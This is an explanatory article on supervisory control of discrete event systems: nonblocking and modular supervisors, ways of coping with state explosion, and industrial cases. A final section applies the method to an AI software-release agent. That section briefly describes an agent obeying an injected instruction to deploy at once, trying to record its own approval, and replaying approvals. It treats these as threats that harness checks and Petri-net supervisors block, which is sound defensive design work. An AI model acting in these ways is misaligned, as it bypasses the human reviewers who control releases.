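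The weaker guarantee also allows more work. Requiring a forced return rules out every change if a snapshot may expire and the provider may never act, whereas nonblocking allows changes as long as recovery is possible. Whether that freedom is worth having depends on how much the provider's help is worth. Because a largest nonblocking supervisor exists, the designer doesn't have to choose an arbitrary limit such as ten inspections.

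Any supervisor that forces a return to a marked state is also nonblocking, so it can allow only what the maximally permissive nonblocking supervisor allows. A designer who later wants this stronger guarantee can start from the nonblocking supervisor already computed and look for a stricter one within it. If no nonblocking supervisor exists, no supervisor can force a return either.

### Who controls the way back

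A designer can choose between the guarantees by checking, for each event on the return path, who can make it happen and whether anything else can happen first.

If a trusted program can issue every event on the return path, and no uncontrollable event can divert the system from it, the designer should ask for a forced return. A pinned snapshot with a script that restores it after a fixed number of inspections meets both conditions, provided the restore command is reliable and the snapshot cannot expire while the script is waiting.

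If only the agent can issue the restore command, nonblocking preserves an option that the agent may never use. A guarantee of return with probability one adds assurance only if the designer has reason to believe the agent will keep proposing the restore, and an attacker can remove that reason. It is safer to let a person or a trusted program issue the same command, so that the return does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

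If the way back depends on an outside party, such as the storage provider, no supervisor can force the return. Unless that party has made a commitment, the designer should class its event as non-progressive, so that it doesn't count as a way back. If there is a commitment, such as a contract to recover lost data within two days, the designer can write it into the requirement as an assumption. The supervisor should then also have to keep useful work possible, as in an obliging game. Otherwise, it may satisfy the requirement by never letting the agent change anything.

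## Combining supervisors and handling large models

The maze has two components of five states each, which gives 25 joint states. Ten components of that size have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint states, and twenty have about 95 trillion. Engineers call this exponential growth state explosion. The worst-case time for computing a supervisor grows with the square of the number of joint states, so each additional five-state component multiplies that time by about 25. *Modular Control of Discrete Event System for Modeling and Mitigating Power System Cascading Failures* (2025) gives state explosion as the reason one central supervisor may not be adequate for a large electricity grid.

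### Limits on any algorithm

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem in general. *On the complexity of supervisory control design in the RW framework* (Gohari and Wonham, 2000) showed that a polynomial-time algorithm for designing supervisors is very unlikely to exist when either the plant consists of m components running concurrently or the legal behaviour is the intersection of n separate requirements. The paper concludes that, in general, a program cannot avoid constructing a state space whose size is exponential in m + n. Rohloff and Lafortune (2002) describe the result as a proof that several problems about the existence of a controller are NP-hard.

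Rohloff and Lafortune (2005) then proved in *PSPACE-completeness of modular supervisory control problems* that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any supervisor can make a plant built from components meet a global requirement. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Many problems of checking a given supervisor are also PSPACE-complete, even when every history counts as complete. Nothing can block in that case, so nonblocking is not the only source of the difficulty.

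The result also implies that a program can decide whether a supervisor exists without storing all the joint states at once, although it may still have to visit exponentially many of them. Rohloff and Lafortune had already remarked that checking a system component by component may save a lot of memory but not much time.

These are worst-case results, so some methods may still work well on systems whose components interact in a limited or regular way, as many engineered systems do.

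### Supervisors that block each other

One way to divide the work is to compute a small supervisor for each requirement and run them together, so that an event can happen only if every supervisor allows it. However, supervisors that are nonblocking on their own may still block when combined.

Suppose a plant starts with the event x and can then finish by p or q. All three events are controllable, and only the finished state is marked. One supervisor disables p and another disables q. Either supervisor alone leaves the plant one way to finish, but together they make it deadlock after x.

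The earlier proof that a least restrictive supervisor exists used a merged supervisor that permits whatever at least one of the originals permits. This keeps every way of finishing. When supervisors run together, only the ways of finishing that all of them permit remain, and there may be none.

Ramadge and Wonham state the condition that rules this out. Write pre(K) for the prefix closure of K. Two languages K₁ and K₂ are nonconflicting if

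pre(K₁ ∩ K₂) = pre(K₁) ∩ pre(K₂)

In words, whenever the two languages share a history, they also share a way to complete it. In the example, K₁ = {xq} and K₂ = {xp} share the histories ε and x but no completed string, so they conflict.

By their Proposition 5.3, two nonblocking supervisors f₁ and f₂ are nonblocking together if and only if the languages K₁ = Lm(G, f₁) and K₂ = Lm(G, f₂) are nonconflicting. Since each supervisor is nonblocking alone, the histories it permits are exactly the prefixes of those it completes. The histories that both permit are therefore pre(K₁) ∩ pre(K₂), and those that both complete are K₁ ∩ K₂. The joint closed loop is nonblocking when every history in pre(K₁) ∩ pre(K₂) is a prefix of one in K₁ ∩ K₂, which is what it means for K₁ and K₂ to be nonconflicting.

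Two languages that contain all their own prefixes never conflict, so rules that only keep the system out of forbidden states can be enforced separately and combined without checking for conflicts. That check is necessary when the rules have to preserve a way back.

### Separately written policies for an agent

This example reuses the snapshot model, with the snapshot pinned and only the starting state, H, marked. A company's records team writes a policy that forbids discarding a snapshot or letting it expire. Under this policy, the agent can still take a snapshot, apply a change and restore the old version, which leads back to H. The operations team announces a change freeze, with a policy that forbids every apply event. Under that policy, the agent can take a snapshot and discard it.

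If both policies are in force, the agent can take a snapshot but can't do anything after that. The first policy prevents it from discarding the snapshot, and the second prevents it from applying a change. Each team could test its own policy thoroughly and find no fault.

Software combines policies in this way when it runs a tool call only if no policy forbids it. Adding a prohibition can turn a safe set of policies into one that traps the agent halfway through a task. An organisation that lets several teams write policies for the same agent should therefore check the combined policies, and check them again whenever a team changes its policy.

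When supervisors conflict, a designer can add another supervisor, called a coordinator, which refuses the events that lead to the blockage. Goorden and colleagues note that a coordinator can restore nonblocking while leaving the combination maximally permissive. In the snapshot example, it would refuse take during the freeze. In the example with x, p and q, it would have to refuse x, but the initial state is unmarked, so no supervisor can satisfy both requirements and someone has to withdraw one of them.

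### What modular supervisors save

Ramadge and Wonham show that when the largest achievable languages for two requirements are nonconflicting, their intersection is the largest achievable language for both requirements together. Two separate supervisors that enforce these languages then jointly allow exactly what a single supervisor for both requirements would allow.

The example is a factory in which two machines feed a buffer and a third takes parts from it. Each machine is a copy of the earlier three-state machine, so the plant has 27 joint states. The buffer must not overflow, and the third machine must not take a part from an empty buffer. The two feeding machines must be repaired in the order in which they broke down, and the third has repair priority over both. A single supervisor for these rules has 96 states and 302 transitions.

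The modular solution uses a small supervisor for each rule. The one that prevents overflow tracks the number of free places in the buffer minus the number of feeding machines at work, and disables new starts when this reaches zero. It must reserve a place when a machine starts because it can't stop the machine from finishing. Together, the small supervisors have the same effect as the large one, and an engineer can read and change each separately.

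Checking the requirements one at a time also takes less computation. If two requirement automata have n states each and the plant has m, checking whether each is controllable takes time of order nm, compared with n²m for their combination. But these figures leave out the check for conflict, which in its simplest form still has to explore the joint states. Su, van Schuppen and Rooda (2008), in *Supervisor Synthesis based on Abstractions of Nondeterministic Automata*, say that this check usually takes too much computation to be practical. The methods below avoid it or make it smaller.

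### Combining components a few at a time

Compositional synthesis simplifies each part of the model before adding the next, so the program never has to build the whole model. *Compositional Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Supervisors using Supervision Equivalence* (Flordal, Malik and colleagues, 2007) demonstrates it on a transfer line. Machine 1 puts parts into a first buffer that holds two, and Machine 2 moves them to a second buffer that holds one. A test unit takes parts from the second buffer and either accepts them or sends them back to the first.

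The program first builds the buffer rules into the plant. Wherever a rule forbids an uncontrollable event, the program makes that event lead to an added state with no way out. A nonblocking supervisor must avoid that state, so the program no longer needs to treat the rules separately.

Next, it combines machine 2 with the second buffer. No other component takes part in machine 2's finish event, so the program can forget the event's name and record only that it is uncontrollable. The combination has five states:

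- machine idle, buffer empty;
- machine working, buffer empty;
- machine idle, buffer full;
- machine working, buffer full;
- machine idle, buffer overflowed.

The overflowed state has no way out, so the program deletes it. It then deletes the state in which the machine is working and the buffer is full, since the machine could finish at any moment. It can do this before examining the rest of the line, because no other component can stop the machine from finishing. Finally, it merges "working, empty" with "idle, full", which leaves two states. An uncontrollable event turns the first of the merged states into the second, so a supervisor that accepts the first must also accept the second.

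The program treats machine 1 and the first buffer in the same way, adds the test unit to the simplified machine 2, and combines the two halves. It can then reduce the model to a single state if a supervisor exists and to no states if none does. The largest automaton it builds has 21 states, compared with 48 for the whole line.

A one-state model contains no instructions, so the program also records which original states each simplified state stands for. The supervisor tracks the original components and uses this record to check whether an event would lead to a permitted joint state. For example, when everything is idle, with the first buffer full and the second empty, it prevents machine 1 from starting but lets machine 2 start.

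Flordal and colleagues prove that these simplifications preserve the least restrictive supervisor. They shrink the models more when events become local early, meaning that only the components already combined use them. If most events involve components that the program has not yet added, it can simplify little, and the intermediate models may grow almost as large as the full one.

### Leaving events out of the model

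Abstraction goes further by discarding events the supervisor does not need. Su and colleagues let the designer choose which events to keep, then construct a smaller automaton without the others. If some sequence of discarded events could leave the plant stuck, the smaller automaton has an extra dead state to represent this. They prove that a supervisor that is nonblocking for the smaller automaton is also nonblocking for the original plant.

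The designer can apply the method to one component at a time, discarding events as soon as no later component needs them. In one example, two machines fetch, process, polish and pack workpieces. Polishing may cause the first machine to fail, and the supervisor can't observe the failure. Whenever the first machine polishes a piece, the second must polish one afterwards, and the second may polish only after the first has done so. If the designer keeps only the fetching and polishing events and a technical starting event, the largest intermediate model has 7 states, compared with 31 for the full plant. The resulting supervisor prevents all polishing, because the first machine might fail permanently if it polished a piece, and the second can't polish before the first.

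Unlike Flordal and colleagues, Su and colleagues do not claim that their supervisor is maximally permissive. Like a supervisor with partial observation, one computed from the smaller model has to treat situations alike if they differ only in discarded events. The smaller automaton may also block where the original plant would not, unless the plant meets a further condition about where its marked states lie. The method may then reject a supervisor that would have worked. For an agent, the supervisor may therefore refuse a harmless call, but it still guarantees a way back.

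An older approach uses projections called "observers". If such a projection shows a continuation as possible, the plant can produce it after every matching history. Su and colleagues object that this condition can force the designer to keep so many events that the model hardly shrinks. Moor, Baier and Wittmann (2013), in *Consistent Abstractions for the Purpose of Supervisory Control*, derive alternative conditions that also guarantee a nonblocking closed loop.

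### Working with sets of states

Symbolic computation changes how the program stores the model without changing the model itself. Ten five-state components have 9,765,625 joint states, and the first component is in its first state in 1,953,125 of them. A program can store that set as the condition "component 1 is in state 1" instead of listing every state. A binary decision diagram stores a set of states in a similar way, as a graph of yes-or-no questions about the state. The program can then find all exposed or stranded states in a set by operating on the diagrams, without checking states one by one.

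The deletions are the same as before, so the supervisor is still maximally permissive. According to Su and colleagues, Ma and Wonham used this technique on a system with 10²⁴ states, but their method is centralised and requires the supervisor to observe every event. Leduc, Lawford and Wonham handled 10²¹ states with a different method, in which components communicate only through interfaces that satisfy certain consistency conditions. Su and colleagues consider these conditions rather strong and say the method gives little guidance on how to design interfaces that meet them.

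Goorden and colleagues computed a single supervisor for a small production line used in vocational training. The model has 75 components, 214 requirements and 5.9 × 10²⁶ joint states. The computation took 370 seconds, which is too short for any program to visit that many states individually.

But a decision diagram is small only if the set it represents has a simple description. Complicated dependencies between components can make the diagram so large that the computation runs out of memory. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to whether a symbolic method will succeed.

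### Models that need no joint check

Sometimes the designer can tell from the form of the model that nothing will block. The simplest case is a set of components that share no events and have no rules connecting them. If an agent looks after twenty databases, each with its own snapshot, the databases have 4²⁰ joint states, or about 1.1 trillion. But the designer can compute a supervisor for each database separately, because each database can return to H without disturbing the others.

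Rules that connect components make this harder. Goorden and colleagues looked for conditions under which such rules can't cause blocking. They require that:

- the components share no events;
- within each component, every state can be reached from every other, and at least one is marked;
- every rule has the form "σ needs C", where σ is a controllable event, and no event has more than one rule;
- C is a list of alternatives, none of which mentions the same component twice;
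- C refers only to sensors, meaning components whose events are all uncontrollable.

A model that meets these conditions needs no synthesis, because its rules form a maximally permissive nonblocking supervisor. A sensor can always move to any of its states, so the condition for every controllable event can eventually become true, and every component can reach its marked state.

The requirement that no alternative mention a component twice catches some contradictions between policies. Suppose one policy allows a deployment only while a maintenance window is open, and another only while it is closed. Written as one rule, they require the window to be both open and closed, so the rule mentions the window twice and fails the check.

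Many practical rules refer to components that the supervisor also controls, which violates the last condition. For these rules, Goorden and colleagues draw a dependency graph, with an arrow from each component a rule restricts to each component the rule mentions. If the arrows form no loop, the model still needs no synthesis. A component that depends only on sensors can always reach all its states, so a component that depends on it can too, and so on through the graph.

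A loop in the graph may or may not cause blocking. Suppose an agent has to stop a running service and unlock its database before maintenance, and only the state with the service stopped and the database unlocked is marked. If "stop" needs the database to be unlocked and "unlock" needs the service to be stopped, neither can happen, and the system is deadlocked. If "unlock" instead needs the service to be running, the graph has the same loop, but the agent can unlock the database and then stop the service.

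Synthesis is therefore necessary only for the components in loops and those that depend on them, directly or indirectly. When two such groups overlap, the designer has to treat them as one. Goorden and colleagues show why with a component that can leave one of its states only by event j or j′. If a supervisor for the first group disables j and a supervisor for the second disables j′, the component is stuck, like the plant with p and q.

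On the production line, this reduced the work to five small problems, the largest with 512 states, each of which took less than a second. A harder test was the control system of the Eerste Heinenoord Tunnel near Rotterdam, with 492 components, 1,668 requirements and 1.87 × 10²²⁶ joint states. The table shows how the different methods fared:

| Method | Outcome for the tunnel |
|---|---|
| One supervisor for the full model | Too large to compute |
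| Compositional synthesis | Ran out of memory (4 GB) |
| Multilevel synthesis, which computes many small supervisors | 220 seconds on average, but both checks for conflict ran out of memory |
| Reduction by dependency graph, then one supervisor for the rest | 19.4 seconds |

The reduction left 157 components and 1,312 requirements, with 1.48 × 10⁸⁷ joint states. The result is still maximally permissive for the whole tunnel. The multilevel supervisors may also be nonblocking together, but nobody can rely on that without the check.

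An agent's model often fails the second condition, because an irreversible action leads to a state from which the component cannot return, such as C in the snapshot model. One remedy is to first compute a supervisor for that component alone. With H marked and the snapshot pinned, this leaves H, A and B, each of which can be reached from the others. The designer can then use this smaller closed loop as the component and add the rules that connect it to the rest. This loses no permissiveness, because every nonblocking supervisor for the whole system must also keep that component out of C.

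### Goals that every endless run must meet

*Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* (Gagliardi, Braberman and Uchitel, 2025) extends compositional synthesis to stronger goals, called GR(1) goals. These require that if certain things happen again and again, certain other things also happen again and again. An example for the snapshot is "if the owner keeps requesting changes, the system keeps returning to H".

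Such a goal neither implies nonblocking nor follows from it. A nonblocking supervisor may let the agent inspect the same change forever while requests keep arriving, which violates the goal. A controller can also satisfy the goal without being nonblocking, by leading the system into a loop where no more requests can arrive and H is unreachable.

Like the forced returns described earlier, GR(1) goals generally have no maximally permissive controller. This is a problem for a compositional method, because any particular controller for one part of the plant may exclude the only behaviour that suits another part. Gagliardi and colleagues solve this by first computing only a "safe" controller for each part, which avoids states from which the goal is certainly out of reach. A most permissive controller of this kind does exist. The program then chooses a strategy that achieves the goal in the last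 step.

They compared this method with synthesis on the full plant for ten families of problems, with 8 GB of memory and a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The compositional method solved more problems in eight families. Some results were:

| Problem family | Problems | Solved on the full plant | Solved compositionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agency | 81 | 50 | 71 |
| Robot search | 81 | 17 | 29 |
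| Dining philosophers | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Cat and mouse | 81 | 20 | 21 |
| Transfer line | 81 | 30 | 29 |
| Air traffic | 81 | 56 | 35 |

In some families, the compositional method solved problems with up to about 1,000 times as many potential states as the largest problem the other method solved. Doubling the other method's memory to 16 GB increased the number of problems it solved by less than 5 per cent.

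The poor results for air traffic come from the order in which the program combined the components. It always took the first two on its list, which were monitors for different altitudes that hardly interact. Combining them produced almost every possible pair of states and left nothing to simplify. With the dining philosophers, the same procedure added neighbours one after another round the table, so some events became local at each step. Gagliardi and colleagues expect a better order to help with air traffic and the transfer line, and their first trials support this.

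The advantage was also much smaller with symbolic tools. In estimates for two such tools, Strix and Spectra, each solved the same number of problems with and without the compositional method. Without it, on the full plant, Strix took over 50 per cent longer, while Spectra was about 20 per cent faster. A designer who already has a symbolic tool may therefore gain little by dividing the plant, at least for goals of this kind.

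## Installing a supervisor, and the industrial record

A computed supervisor is a table of permitted events. A lock gate or a motor moves only when a program sends it a command, so installing a supervisor requires adding software that reads the sensors, tracks the state and picks a permitted command. The proofs cover only the table, and the added software can break their guarantees.

### A controller has to choose

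In the theory, the supervisor allows a set of events and the plant produces one of them, but many real machines start nothing on their own. *Implementation considerations in supervisory control* (Dietrich, Malik and colleagues, 2002) therefore defines an implementation as a supervisor that enables at most one controllable event at a time, which engineers can read as a command to the plant. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* describes a similar idea from later work, the directed controller. An implementation never enables an event that the original supervisor disables, so it's just as safe, but it may block.

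Morgenstern and Schneider show this in *Synthesizing Deterministic Controllers in Supervisory Control* with a machine that can do two tasks. From idle, "start A" leads to the state Task A and "start B" to the state Task B. An uncontrollable finish event leads from each back to idle. Starting the second task while the first is running breaks the machine for good. Only Task B is marked.

The maximally permissive supervisor prevents either task from starting while the other is running, and allows both starts at idle. It is nonblocking because the machine can always return to idle and start B. But a programmer still has to decide which command the controller sends at idle, and the obvious code sends the first allowed command in a list. If start A comes first, the controller sends it every time. The machine then alternates between idle and Task A forever and never reaches the only marked state,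 even though the supervisor is correct.

Dietrich and colleagues give properties that ensure every implementation of a system is nonblocking, so the programmer may choose any of them. One simple test is whether every cycle in the closed loop passes through a marked state, as in the snapshot model. If so, any choice of allowed commands leads to a marked state, as long as the controller keeps sending them and the plant responds. The two-task machine fails this test because the cycle between idle and Task A does not pass through Task B.

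Yet a good controller for that machine exists, namely one that always starts B. Morgenstern and Schneider find it by changing the backward search from the marked states. Their search records events as well as states. It records an event at a state only if three things hold: the event leads to a state already collected, so does every uncontrollable event possible there, and no earlier round recorded an event for the same state. For the two-task machine it goes as follows:

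1. The search starts with Task B.
2. The first round adds idle and records start B there.
3. The second round adds Task A, because its finish event leads to idle.
4. In the third round, start A would now lead from idle to a collected state, but idle already has an event from an earlier round, so the search leaves start A out.

Outside the marked states, every recorded event brings the system closer to one, so the controller may pick any of them. The result is a forced return, the stronger guarantee that every run reaches a marked state. Morgenstern and Schneider prove that their algorithm finds such a controller whenever one exists, assuming that a task, once started, finishes. Under this controller, though, the machine never does task A. If both tasks matter, the controller needs memory, for instance of which task it did last.

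The choice of tool affects how much of this work is left to the programmer. *Comparative Case Studies of Reactive Synthesis and Supervisory Control* (Ramezani, Krook and colleagues, 2019) compares Supremica, a supervisory control tool, with TuLiP, a reactive synthesis tool. It notes that supervisory control tools generally return all winning strategies and reactive synthesis tools only one. In one example, two players take turns removing one, two or three sticks from a pile of seven, and whoever takes the last stick loses. The first player can be sure of winning only by taking two sticks and then leaving one on the next turn, so both tools return that strategy and the programmer has nothing to choose.

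### Commands without end

A controller can also issue commands forever without waiting for the plant. In *Modular Control-Loop Detection*, Malik and Malik describe a dosing tank in a chemical plant, with an inlet valve, an outlet valve, and sensors at the bottom and the top. The two valves must never be open together, filling and emptying may start only on request, and the tank must fill completely before it empties and empty completely before it fills. After a request, a controller can obey all these rules while endlessly opening and closing the inlet valve.

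Malik and Malik add two rules that remove the problem. The inlet valve may open only when the tank is empty and close only when the tank is full. The outlet valve may open only when the tank is full and close only when the tank is empty.

A program can find such loops by ignoring all events except the controller's commands and looking for cycles among the remaining transitions. For a single automaton, this takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions. A model with many components rarely needs a search of all its joint states, because any loop in the whole is also a loop in each part, so if one part has no loop of commands, neither does the whole. For the tank, checking the outlet valve together with one of the new rules shows that no loop contains an outlet command, and checking the inlet valve with the other rule shows the same for inlet commands, so there is no need to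 build the full model.

The check for blocking choices is still needed alongside this one. The two-task machine has no loop of commands, because after starting a task the controller must wait for it to finish, but the machine can still miss Task B forever.

### Events that arrive late or together

The theory also assumes that events happen one at a time and that the supervisor learns of each immediately. In the maze with the cat and the mouse, the supervisor leaves both animals' front doors open while both are at home, and shuts one animal's door as soon as the other leaves. If the supervisor learns a second late that the cat has left, the mouse can leave during that second, which puts the system in the deadlock that the supervisor was computed to avoid. Opening only one front door at a time would prevent this, provided the controller confirms that the first animal is still at home before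 it opens the second door.

Industrial machines usually run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small computers that repeatedly read all their inputs, calculate, and set all their outputs. The software has to infer an event from a change in a signal between two readings. If someone presses and releases a button between readings, the software misses it. If two sensors change between the same two readings, the software can't determine which changed first. Basile and Chiacchio (2007), in *On the Implementation of Supervised Control of Discrete Event Systems*, say that industrial use can be limited by the mismatch between supervisors, which are asynchronous and leave choices open, and PLCs and PCs, which are synchronous.

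One response is to include time in the model. In sampled-data supervisory control, the passing of time is an event called "tick". As soon as an event that the controller could prohibit becomes possible in the closed loop, the supervisor must disable the tick, which forces that event to happen before time moves on. The model therefore specifies when the controller acts. *Automatic Disablement of tick Event in Sampled-Data Supervisory Control* (Mahmood and Leduc, 2023) develops this approach further.

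Otherwise, a designer can check which delays matter. If a command and an uncontrollable event can occur in either order and lead to the same state, a late report does no harm. The snapshot model fails this test at B if the snapshot can expire, because a restore command that the controller sends just before the expiry may arrive just after it, when there is nothing to restore.

### A supervisor in a theme-park vehicle

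In 2009, engineers in the Netherlands installed computed supervisors in the multimover, a battery-powered vehicle that carries visitors through theme parks by following a wire in the floor. The case is useful because it covers every step from the model to the working vehicle.

The model had 17 components, including buttons, lights, proximity sensors, motors and the battery. The vehicle had to slow down for an obstacle within about six metres, stop for one within a metre, and switch off after a collision, a motor fault or a low battery. The marked states included the one in which an operator has reset the vehicle, so the supervisor guaranteed that a reset always remained possible. Computing the supervisors took a few seconds, and checking that the separately computed supervisors did not conflict took about an hour.

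The control program had two parts. One took reported events from a queue and updated the state. Once the queue was empty, the other searched for an allowed command, checked the queue again for new events, and sent the command. The second check shortened the period in which the controller could act on an outdated state but did not eliminate it, though the controller never did so in tests. The slower of two versions processed a change of state within 80 milliseconds and the faster within 20. The supervisor's choices didn't depend on the order in which uncontrollable events arrived.

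The program chose the first allowed command it found, the same method that traps the two-task machine. The engineers relied on simulations that had shown no endless loops of commands. This was limited evidence, because a simulation can miss a loop and a system without such loops can still fail to reach a marked state.

The project also produced a rare figure for the time synthesis saves. The company's project leader estimated that adding one sensor and a few requirements took two working days with the usual process, including design, programming and tests. With synthesis it took about four hours. This was a single change, and the people comparing the methods were promoting synthesis, so the ratio is at best a rough guide to the time saved.

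### Checking the model before trusting the result

Synthesis guarantees that the supervisor fits the model and the requirements, so engineers have to check those two for mistakes. They usually start with simulation. The multimover's engineers used the CIF tools to step through the closed loop, pressing each button and activating each sensor to see whether the supervisor disabled the right commands. They then repeated the scenarios on a test rack and finally on a real vehicle. In operation, the program kept checking the model and switched the vehicle off if an event occurred that was impossible in the model's current state.

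Inspecting the refusals is just as important. For a small model, an engineer can trace each refusal back to the forbidden or stranded state that caused it. This is not feasible for a large model, but engineers can inspect the requirements in bulk. Fokkink, in *Formal Stuff can be Surprisingly Useful*, uses a matrix with a row and a column for every component, where each entry counts the requirements that mention both. When his colleagues drew it up for a waterway lock at Tilburg, one of several stop buttons with the same purpose had far fewer links than the others. Someone had typed "stop4" in several places where "stop3" belonged. Synthesis would not have caught the error, because the mistyped requirements were still valid requirements for a different button.

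In the same matrix, components with no links pointed to wrongly formulated requirements, and separate groups of components that were not linked to each other pointed to missing requirements.

Some errors concern physics and do not appear in such a matrix. Goorden and colleagues warn that a supervisor that is free of deadlock in a model that treats sensors and actuators as independent may still deadlock on the real machine. Suppose a badly written rule lets a gate's closing motor start only when the "gate closed" sensor is on. In a model where the sensor can change at any time, the motor can always start eventually. On the real machine, the sensor changes only when the gate moves, and an open gate cannot close until the motor starts, so it stays open. A hardware test would reveal this at once. A model that links the sensor to the motor would too, but it would no longer meet the conditions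 under which engineers can skip synthesis.

### Locks, bridges and a hospital scanner

The largest applications are in Dutch infrastructure. Rijkswaterstaat, which manages the country's main roads and waterways, had good reason to look for better control software. Fokkink recounts from press reports that in January 2019 the agency found that software problems had made the bridge and lock controls on the Afsluitdijk, a long sea dam, unreliable. It had replaced those controls in 2016. Attentive operators prevented any injuries, but the agency had to add staff and cameras, and expected a lasting repair to take another 18 months to two years.

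Fokkink's colleagues used 51 component models and 198 requirements for the lock at Tilburg. A single supervisor would have had a size of 6.0 × 10²⁴ on Fokkink's measure. Using 34 supervisors instead, and separately treating the components that connect to almost everything else, such as the emergency stop, reduced the size to 7.7 × 10⁶.

How engineers write requirements affects these figures. One rule for the lock lists five conditions under which opening a gate is unsafe, including an open gate at the other end, unequal water levels and a traffic light that is not red. Fokkink recommends splitting this rule into 17 smaller requirements that together mean the same thing. Each then connects fewer components, which makes the model easier to divide.

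Fokkink reports that Rijkswaterstaat uses the approach to generate control software automatically for large projects, and he shows one example in operation, the rotating Oisterwijksebaan bridge. Work on tunnels and storm surge barriers has followed. He gives no fault rates from before and after adoption, so the examples show that synthesised controllers can run real infrastructure, but not how much they reduce failures.

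His introductory example is the patient table of an MRI scanner, which moves in and out of the machine and up and down. The model includes the motors, brakes, a clutch and several sensors, and has 10,368 states, few enough to compute a supervisor without dividing the model into parts. In a simplified version with only the two motors, each either moving or stopped, the supervisor excludes only one of the four combinations, in which the table moves horizontally and vertically at once.

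### How much the precedent proves

These plants suit the method unusually well. Their designers know every sensor and actuator in advance, and each has only a few states. Most components work in cycles, so they can return to any state they have left. The requirements come from established safety analyses and are often close to the form the method needs. Goorden and colleagues point to a Rijkswaterstaat specification for waterway locks with 16 safety requirements, each describing a state of the lock and the actions the controller must not take in it.

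Goorden and colleagues found that in several of these applications, synthesis added no restrictions to the engineers' own requirements, which is to the engineers' credit. The benefit in these cases therefore came from precise models, generated code and a proof that nothing could block, and very little came from the algorithm's ability to find overlooked traps. The multimover's four hours are a similar case, since most of the saving came from changing a model instead of a program.

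Modelling therefore takes the most effort. With synthesis, engineers debug the requirements instead of the code. The multimover's engineers found automata and logical conditions intuitive, but warned that people need time to learn to model well. They also had to write the interface between the supervisor and the hardware by hand, as every new system requires.

Adoption has been slow. The multimover's engineers thought the barrier to industrial use would stay too high until commercial engineering software included synthesis. About a decade later, Goorden and colleagues wrote that supervisory control theory was still not widely accepted in industry after 30 years of research. Engineers now have a maintained toolkit, Eclipse ESCET, which includes CIF and stores sets of states as decision diagrams. But the vehicle, the lock, the bridge and the tunnels all come from one circle of researchers in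 Eindhoven and their partners, so they are weak evidence that other organisations could do the same without that expertise.

The industrial record has the least evidence on systems where a way back is hardest to keep. Few commands in these plants are irreversible by design. A lock gate that has opened can close again, and a vehicle that has stopped can restart after a reset. An AI agent with access to a company's systems, however, may have many irreversible commands available.

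## Applying the method to an AI agent that releases software

In a preprint of October 2026, Gu and Zhu model the release agent from the introduction, which tests and scans a patch and gets approval before deploying it. They change the model step by step and compute a supervisor for each of five versions. In three of these versions, the agent can never release a patch, even a harmless one.

### Places, marks and transitions

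The model is a Petri net, which consists of places that hold marks, transitions that move the marks, and arrows between places and transitions. A transition is enabled, meaning it can fire, if every place with an arrow to it holds a mark. When it fires, it removes one mark from each of those places and adds one to each place it has an arrow to. For example, "request review" might take a mark from "tests passed" and put one in "review pending".

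The state of the net is the number of marks in each place. The firing of a transition is an event, and each transition is either controllable or uncontrollable. The earlier definitions and the algorithm therefore apply unchanged, as long as the net has finitely many states.

These marks are unrelated to marked states. The states that must stay reachable are Gu and Zhu's terminal states, which a finished run never leaves.

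### Four checks on every tool call

The language model writes its proposal as text. The software around it, which Gu and Zhu call the execution harness, runs the proposed call only if it passes four checks:

1. The proposal maps to a known controllable transition that belongs to this agent.
2. A validator accepts the call's arguments, for instance because the target server is on a list of permitted ones.
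3. The transition is enabled in the net's current state.
4. The supervisor allows it.

If the agent obeys a hidden instruction to deploy at once, its proposal maps to the transition "start rollout", which begins putting new software into production. The third check fails because the place "approved" is empty. The instruction's wording can't change this result because it isn't part of the net. If the agent instead tries to record an approval itself, the first check fails because "approve" is reserved for the human reviewer. The supervisor is needed when a step is possible but unsafe, such as publishing a release after an incident has frozen all releases.

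Gu and Zhu's rule for reducing retries applies here too. If the agent requests a premature rollout on more than 43 of every 60 calls between the tests and the scan, the supervisor saves calls by making the agent run the scan first.

The net and the supervisor don't check content. A patch with a hidden back door goes through if it passes the tests and the reviewer approves it. A permitted call can also carry a stolen password in its arguments unless the validator catches it, and Gu and Zhu don't analyse the validator.

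### Approvals that are used up

Many programs record an approval as a flag. The deployment tool checks that the flag is set, deploys, and leaves it set. If the agent asks again, or an attacker replays the request, the same approval permits a second deployment. The Petri-net equivalent is a transition that takes the mark from "approved" and puts it straight back.

In the release agent's net, starting a rollout takes the mark and doesn't return it. The number of marks in "approved" is then always

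marks at the start + approvals − rollouts

and since it can't be negative, a net that starts with no approvals never allows more rollouts than approvals. This follows from the arrows alone, so nobody has to list the states to prove it, and it holds for any number of approvals. A finite automaton can't enforce the rule without an upper limit on that number. After three approvals it would have to allow three rollouts, after five approvals five, and so on, so it would need a separate state for every number of unused approvals.

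A mark can also carry data. If each approval includes a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the approved patch, the transition can require a matching digest, so nobody can use the approval of one patch for another.

Budgets work the same way. If a place starts with 20 marks and each tool call uses one up, the agent can make at most 20 calls. Gu and Zhu point out that such a place doesn't ensure nonblocking, because the budget may run out before the run can finish. If undoing a change also takes a call, an agent that uses its last call on something else can no longer undo the change. A supervisor computed from a model that includes the budget would disallow that other call, so the last one stays available for the undo.

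This works only if the harness creates exactly one mark for each human decision. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, measured how often agents request the same action again when they can't tell whether the first attempt succeeded. In 10,152 runs with three families of language models, the agents did so 39.8 per cent of the time. The rate was 58 per cent when the tool's acknowledgement was lost. A system that issued a single-use token for each request rejected every used token but issued a new one when the agent repeated its request, so one confirmation from the user could authorize two transfers.

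In Xu and colleagues' tests, the remedy was to keep a lasting record of the confirmation and how many uses it permits. In the release agent's net, "approve" must therefore fire only once for each confirmation, even if the message arrives twice. The outside service must also recognise a repeated request, or a retry after a lost acknowledgement may take effect a second time.

### Five versions of the release process

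The full release net has 20 places and 18 transitions. It starts with one task, one reviewer, one slot for a release and no freeze. An incident may freeze releases at any time, and a rollout can start only when no freeze is in force. A state is forbidden if a release went live during a freeze. A run is finished when the release is live, the agent has aborted a rollout, or a failed test or rejected review has ended the work.

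For each version, the table gives the total number of states, the number the program keeps when it requires only safety, and the number it keeps when it also requires nonblocking.

| Version | States | Kept for safety | Kept for safety and nonblocking | Deployment possible |
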